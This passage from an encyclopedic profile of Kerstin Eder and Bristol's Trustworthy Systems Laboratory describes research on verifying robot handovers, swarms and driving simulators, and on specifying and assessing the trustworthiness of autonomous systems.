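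The formal model was harder to correct. When the researchers put in the sensor failure rates from the laboratory, it still gave almost 100%. They had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each separate reading and then allowed another try. They changed the model so that each sensor gave one result per handover, then added the other failures. The final figure is the product of four success rates:

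```
Pressure sensor works             0.929
Location sensor works    × 0.969 = 0.900
Grip holds               × 0.980 = 0.882
Movement planner works   × 0.998 = 0.880
```

All three methods now gave a success rate of about 88%, enough for the prototype but not for the factory. Their agreement is less impressive because all three relied on the same 100 laboratory attempts. Those attempts gave both the laboratory figure of 88% and the first three rates in the formal calculation, so the formal result was almost bound to match. The researchers had also tuned the simulator to them. With only 100 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to 93%, far wider than the differences between the methods.

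Webster and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate. The comparison was more useful for exposing errors, namely the dropped objects, the misuse of the sensor rates and the crash. They also found that each method could check things that another couldn't. For example, the formal model contained no speeds, so it couldn't be used to check the robot's starting speed limit, which the robot broke in 20 of 98 laboratory tests and 63 of 500 simulations.

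Methods can also agree because they miss the same error. One requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. This held in all 53 simulation checks, and with a probability of 100% in the formal model. But the simulation monitor treated positive sensor readings as proof that the person was ready, so it couldn't detect a release caused by a false reading.

The formal model couldn't detect one either, because the researchers had set the rate of false positive readings to zero. They did so because none had occurred in the laboratory, where every volunteer was ready and trying to take the object each time. The volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight of the ten already worked with or studied robots. Neither method therefore tested whether the robot might drop an object because it wrongly detected a hand. This resembles the overly tight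 input restrictions that Eder warns about in chip verification.

### Applying the approach to robot swarms

In a swarm, the group's behaviour emerges from many interactions, so it is hard to predict from one robot's program. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, including Eder, applied the corroborative approach to five robots in a model cloakroom. The robots moved at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to take to a deposit area.

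The safety requirements came from AERoS, a process Eder had helped develop for assuring the behaviour of swarms. It also covers how to choose verification methods. For a robot with a faulty wheel, *AERoS* (2023) suggests simulation or physical tests, because its motion is hard to model formally, but it recommends probabilistic formal verification for checking a swarm's ability to adapt.

In the cloakroom, no robot was allowed into a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one could be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots could stand still outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds, which meant that none could if there were five robots.

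The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones with realistic physics, and five trials with real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. They used the simulation data to build formal models of the whole swarm. These models tracked how many robots were searching, avoiding obstacles or carrying objects, instead of representing each robot separately. The researchers then checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

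All the methods showed that robots entered the red zone. In the model built from the simple simulations, the first violation came at step 11 of 200. But the methods disagreed about how long the violations lasted:

| Situation | Average time in detailed simulation | Average time with real robots |
|---|---:|---:|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
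| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some differences, because the robots moved randomly and small inaccuracies in the simulation built up over time. More trials might have brought the averages closer together, but physical tests were too expensive. The cameras also lost track of robots that went under carriers, once for almost 23 seconds.

The agreement that the swarm was unsafe justified changing the design, but it was an easy result to get because the robots wandered at random and nothing in the arena directed them away from the fire exit. The formal models also weren't fully independent of the simulations, since the researchers had built them from the simulations. Webster and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that when engineers use two methods on the same model, an error in the model can affect both results.

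The differences in the table would matter much more for a swarm that rarely broke the rule, because a simulator that underestimates crowding by a factor of four could make an unsafe system look acceptable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), which discusses the handover study among other cases, lists turning promising verification techniques into convincing evidence for deployment as a continuing difficulty across the field.

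### Designing for verification

In the abstract for a teaching session, *Practical Techniques for Verification and Validation of Robots*, Eder proposed that engineers design autonomous systems "for verification". They would design more systematically and consider from the beginning how they will check the finished system.

The researchers organised the handover code, for example, as a state machine with separate blocks for waiting, moving, sensing and releasing. This made the agents much easier to build, because 264 statements of code became 12 plans. It also let the researchers see which stage of the handover their tests had missed.

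The swarm's designers had to make a similar change after they started. Their first simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, so a robot went straight from picking one up to searching for the next. The designers added the state at the verification engineers' request. In future work, Abeywickrama and colleagues want both groups to review the state machine before anyone builds the simulation. They also propose placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit, programming the robots to keep away from it, and repeating the checks.

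## Leading the Trustworthy Systems Laboratory: programme, projects and honours

Eder introduced design verification into Bristol's computer science degree in 2002. According to Electronicstalk's *University leads in design verification training* (2008), this made Bristol the first British university to train computer science undergraduates in the skills of a professional verification engineer, and it was still the only one in 2008. Eder was a Senior Lecturer in 2008 and still held that post in July 2012, when Hupcey introduced the interview about the course. The promotion to Reader probably came between then and September 2015, because the homepage on which Eder used that title announces a workshop for that month. Eder was a professor and head of the Trustworthy Systems Laboratory by 27 October 2020, when Bristol Robotics Laboratory published *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to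 investigate trustworthiness of future robots* (2020).

The laboratory's origins are less clear. The University of Bristol's *About* page describes it as new but gives no founding date and names no founder. The laboratory had put code online by March 2020, when Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues consulted it for *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). On the staff page, Eder says she set up the energy workshops and established verification as a subject at Bristol, but she does not mention founding the laboratory. The omission means little, because much of that text dates from the start of the ENTRA energy project.

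The University of Bristol's *People* page lists Eder, David May, Peter Flach and Steven Ramsay as the laboratory's four core members. May had started the energy workshops with Eder, and Flach had worked with her on learning rules from processor tests. Together, the four cover system design, verification, machine learning and AI.

### Trust, trustworthiness and three routes to confidence

The University of Bristol distinguishes trust from trustworthiness in its introduction to the laboratory. Trust is people's attitude to a system, and they can gain, lose and regain it even if the system stays the same. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, and engineers should be able to demonstrate it.

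Most drivers trust their car's brakes without thinking about it. In a master's project supported by the laboratory and the security company Thales, a student with little prior experience needed only a few lines of code to stop a modern braking system from working correctly. The project used a test card that reproduces the network connecting a car's electronic parts.

The university describes three routes to confidence in a system: simple design, transparency, and verification and validation.

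Simple design makes a system easier to understand and therefore to check. Eder supervised a thesis, *Integrated hardware garbage collection for real-time embedded systems*, on a common source of complexity. Garbage collection frees memory that a program no longer needs. When software does this, it can interrupt the program at unpredictable moments, which is a problem for a device that must respond by a deadline. Dedicated hardware can do the work alongside the program, so engineers have fewer interruptions to account for.

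Transparency means letting people see how a system makes decisions or uses resources. ENTRA applied this to energy use, and Eder continued the work on other processors. In July 2021, Eder and K. Nikov published data for a power model of the GR712RC, a chip with LEON3 processors, according to the University of Bristol's *Personal profile* of Eder.

Verification and validation combine proof, realistic simulation and well-chosen tests, as in the laboratory's work on driverless vehicles in the CAPRI project. Simple systems are easier to verify, and an explanation of a machine-learning system's decision gives engineers something to check.

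### Driverless pods and delivery vans

CAPRI, led by the engineering company AECOM, brought together 20 businesses, universities and other organisations to develop driverless pods, small vehicles that carry passengers on the last stretch of a journey. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* page describes plans for four trials. The pods would start on private land near Bristol and then carry the public around a shopping-centre car park. The last two trials would take place at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, first in pedestrian areas and then on the roads around the park.

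The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory's task was to help devise a "Digital MOT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness test. According to the University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)* page, researchers at Warwick would supply knowledge of how accidents happen and the Bristol team would turn it into tests. Nobody can test every situation a pod might meet, and there is no strong proof of the whole vehicle. The university therefore presents the project as an example of one of the laboratory's central questions, how to build convincing evidence without such a proof.

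ROBOPILOT applied similar methods to electric delivery vans. The vehicle manufacturer Arrival led the project, whose partners included the delivery company UPS. The van's software would combine maps with readings from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with light. As in CAPRI, staff from the two Bristol universities were responsible for checking the software that makes the driving decisions. Both projects needed extensive simulation, so their results would depend on how well the simulator worked.

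### Whether a game engine can repeat a test

Many driving simulators use game engines, the software that calculates movement and draws the scenes in video games. In a study partly funded by CAPRI and ROBOPILOT, Chance and colleagues, including Eder, examined whether such a simulator gives the same result when engineers repeat a test. If it doesn't, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure while looking for the bug, and their coverage results may change from run to run.

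A game engine repeatedly reads inputs, calculates movement and draws the scene. Many games base the length of each movement step on how long the previous picture took to draw. This keeps the game responsive on different computers, but a busy computer may calculate a car's path in different steps from an idle one. The researchers removed this source of variation by fixing the step at 0.05 seconds.

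They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on the Unreal Engine, and set up six scenarios at a T-junction. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, so any difference between runs came from the simulator or the computer. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times, recorded every position each tenth of a second, and used other programs to load the computer's processors up to 95%.

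For each car or pedestrian at each moment, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its position across the repeated runs, which measures how widely the positions spread around their average. They reported the largest value and set a limit of 1 centimetre, because they wanted to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

| Scenario | Largest deviation in all results | Largest deviation before a collision, at up to 75% load |
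|---|---:|---:|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, with a car hitting the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians who collide | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Even 7 centimetres of variation between runs could change a test result. If a car must stay 1.5 metres from a pedestrian and drives past at an average distance of 1.55 metres, it could pass the test on one run and fail on the next.

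The largest deviations came after collisions. When a car hit the pedestrian about six seconds into the test, its path immediately began to vary between runs. About five seconds later, the path of the other car, which had not been involved, began to vary too. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision. Engineers can still learn whether a car crashes, but they can't rely on the simulator to show what happens next, such as a second crash.

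They also recommend keeping the computer's load to 75% or less. Load probably matters because a busy computer switches between tasks in a different order each time. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but didn't remove it. Unreal's own settings for more repeatable behaviour made no significant difference.

With both limits in place, every scenario stayed within 1 centimetre, though one reached 0.98. The researchers had chosen the limits after seeing these same results, so new runs could exceed the tolerance. They used only one computer and acknowledged that the figures might not apply to others, so they set out a procedure for engineers to measure the variation on their own systems. The study also left out self-driving software, which could add more variation.

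Rare differences between runs are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but three differed by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, an engineer who ran the test 100 times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no difference. A repeatable simulator can also be inaccurate, because it can produce the same wrong answer every time.

### Systems that change after testing

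In November 2020 the University of Bristol began a project on systems whose functions change while they are in use, with £3 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The project ran until April 2024 and was one of six "nodes" in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, each responsible for one aspect of trust. The aerospace engineer Shane Windsor led the project, and Eder was a co-investigator. The university's *Academic staff* page also lists specialists in robot swarms, soft robotics, risk and bioethics.

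When the Bristol Robotics Laboratory announced the grant, Eder contrasted systems that do only what their programmers specified with systems that respond to changes in their surroundings or their users' needs. Eder said the ability to adapt can make systems "more useful, but also less predictable". Engineers usually write the requirements, build the system and test it before release. If the system then changes, the test results may no longer apply to it.

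In one of the node's experiments, summarised on the University of Bristol's website, researchers trained programs in simulation to control the pitch of a small uncrewed aircraft, then tested them on a real aircraft in a wind tunnel. A program trained on a very accurate simulation and one trained on simulations with randomly varied conditions both worked well at first. The researchers then altered the aircraft, for example by making it harder to rotate and enlarging a control surface. The program trained under varied conditions still performed well, but the one trained on the accurate simulation failed.

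### Writing down what trustworthy behaviour means

In September 2021 researchers from across the UKRI programme held a workshop on how to specify trustworthy behaviour. It led to *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), with Eder as the last of 15 authors. The paper argues that proof, testing and monitoring all need a specification to check against, but that people often rely on common sense to fill gaps in the rules.

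Britain's Highway Code, for example, tells drivers to return to the left promptly after overtaking, but without cutting in front of the other vehicle. Human learners spend much of their training on how to interpret such rules, but a program needs something more exact. Another rule tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. To check whether a car obeys it, engineers have to assume how other drivers will behave, and the result may be wrong if those drivers act differently.

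Even an apparently exact rule can depend on an assumption too obvious for a person to mention. Suppose engineers ask a tool to generate a control program for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. If nobody has specified that walls stay still, the tool allows for walls that move into the robot and reports that no program can meet the requirement. Adding the assumption solves the problem, but an engineer first has to notice that it is missing, which is much harder on a busy street than in a warehouse.

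In other cases no complete set of rules exists. Radiologists have never written down everything they look for in a scan, so developers may specify a medical AI system only by how closely it matches an expert's answers. The system could then score well by using irrelevant features of the images, as researchers found with AI that detected COVID-19 from X-rays.

Some requirements also conflict. A driverless car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits until the way is clear, but it may then never get through. A human driver would creep forward. The paper doesn't specify how much risk a car may take to make progress, and it notes that many of the social norms involved have no written standard. Several reasonable definitions of fairness can also be impossible to satisfy at once.

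Abeywickrama and colleagues present ten research challenges and leave putting such specifications into formal notation for later. They propose combining formal checks with less formal methods such as independent audits. Regulators would first have to establish who is responsible for what, because many failures begin with mistakes in the organisation that designs or operates a system.

### Deciding whether a system is trustworthy enough

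*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) turns some of these ideas into a procedure. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and grouped the qualities they found into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", which means how easily a regulator can understand and check the system. Eder was one of the five authors, who came from the laboratory and the engineering company Frazer-Nash.

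The assessment has six stages:

1. People with an interest in the system, such as users, developers and regulators, choose the qualities that matter and rate the risk attached to each.
2. Assessors find standards and measures for those qualities, or write specifications where no suitable standard exists.
3. Engineers check each quality. One method may be enough for a low risk, but a high risk calls for matching evidence from several independent methods, as in the laboratory's earlier corroborative work.
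4. Assessors decide whether the evidence is sufficient for the risk.
5. They present the results in a form that suits the audience, from a detailed chart to a simple star rating.
6. Developers improve and reassess a system that fails. A system that passes may still need monitoring in use, especially if it can change.

In one example, an imaginary robot swarm exceeds the minimum score for completing its task, but too many robots stand idle. The operator can see this on the chart and respond by using fewer robots.

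The star rating has three levels. The lowest requires one assessment method and applies only to low-risk uses. The highest applies to uses at any level of risk and requires evidence from at least two different methods, full compliance with guidelines, and extensive work to match users' trust to what the system can do.

The procedure makes the evidence easier to compare, but people still decide what counts as trustworthy. They choose the qualities, set the risk levels and, where no standard exists, agree on what the system must achieve. A manufacturer and a pedestrian might disagree about all of these, and the paper gives no rule for settling the dispute. It returns to the car in the market square and concludes that the right balance may depend on the application and local culture.

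This complicates the laboratory's distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Engineers can demonstrate that a system meets the standard people chose, but they can't demonstrate in the same way that the standard is the right one. A system could also get too high a rating because many methods were used to check it. In the robot handover study, different methods missed the same possible error because they shared an assumption. Chance and colleagues ask for independent evidence, but assessors would have to examine such assumptions to know whether the evidence was independent. Chance and colleagues call the procedure a vision and did not try it on a real system.

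### Manufacturing and other work up to 2026

Eder has since joined two larger efforts to bring AI into industry, besides the APRIL electronics hub. In February 2025 Bristol became a founder member of TechWorks-AI, a network of companies, universities and other organisations. The theme of its launch at Bletchley Park was trustworthy AI. Eder said in a statement that membership would help the university apply its AI research to real problems (Industrial News, *TechWorks-AI Launches at Bletchley Park with Leading Industry, Academic, and Government Experts*, 2025).

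The other is Co-AIMS, a research hub on AI for sustainable manufacturing. In its outline proposal, published by EPSRC (2024), the team planned to develop autonomous machines that cooperate and tolerate faults, and a platform for designing, assessing and validating them. The hub covers industries such as cars, aerospace, clean energy and food, according to Cranfield University's *New research hub aiming to transform UK manufacturing*.

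Niels Lohse of the University of Birmingham leads Co-AIMS, whose other university partners are Bristol, Nottingham, Oxford, Sheffield and Cranfield. Its EPSRC funding is £13.7 million according to the University of Birmingham's page *New research hub could revolutionise AI-based manufacturing*, but £11 million according to an announcement published by the Chemical Industries Association.

The University of Bristol's *Co-AIMS* record lists Eder as principal investigator from 31 October 2025 to 30 October 2032. Another Bristol record lists Sabine Hauert, a specialist in robot swarms who also worked on the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems node, with the same title and dates. The title evidently doesn't mean either leads the whole hub. Eder's staff page also uses "principal investigator" for the node, but then gives Eder's actual role as co-investigator.

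Eder's 2026 publications cover other kinds of systems. They include a February article on a digital model of a wireless network whose devices communicate by both light and radio, and a June conference abstract on how much traffic a set of signals can handle.

### Honours

Eder's main known honour is the "Excellence in Engineering" prize from the Royal Academy of Engineering, but its year and citation are uncertain. Eder's older homepage mentions the academy's sponsorship of the Xmos secondment but no prize, and Eder's University of Bristol research profile lists none.

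Industry also recognised Eder's teaching. When Cadence chose Bristol to head its academic network in Europe, it invited Eder to speak at the network's symposium in Munich in April 2008, Electronicstalk reported. The talk was about how to set up design verification within an undergraduate computer science degree.
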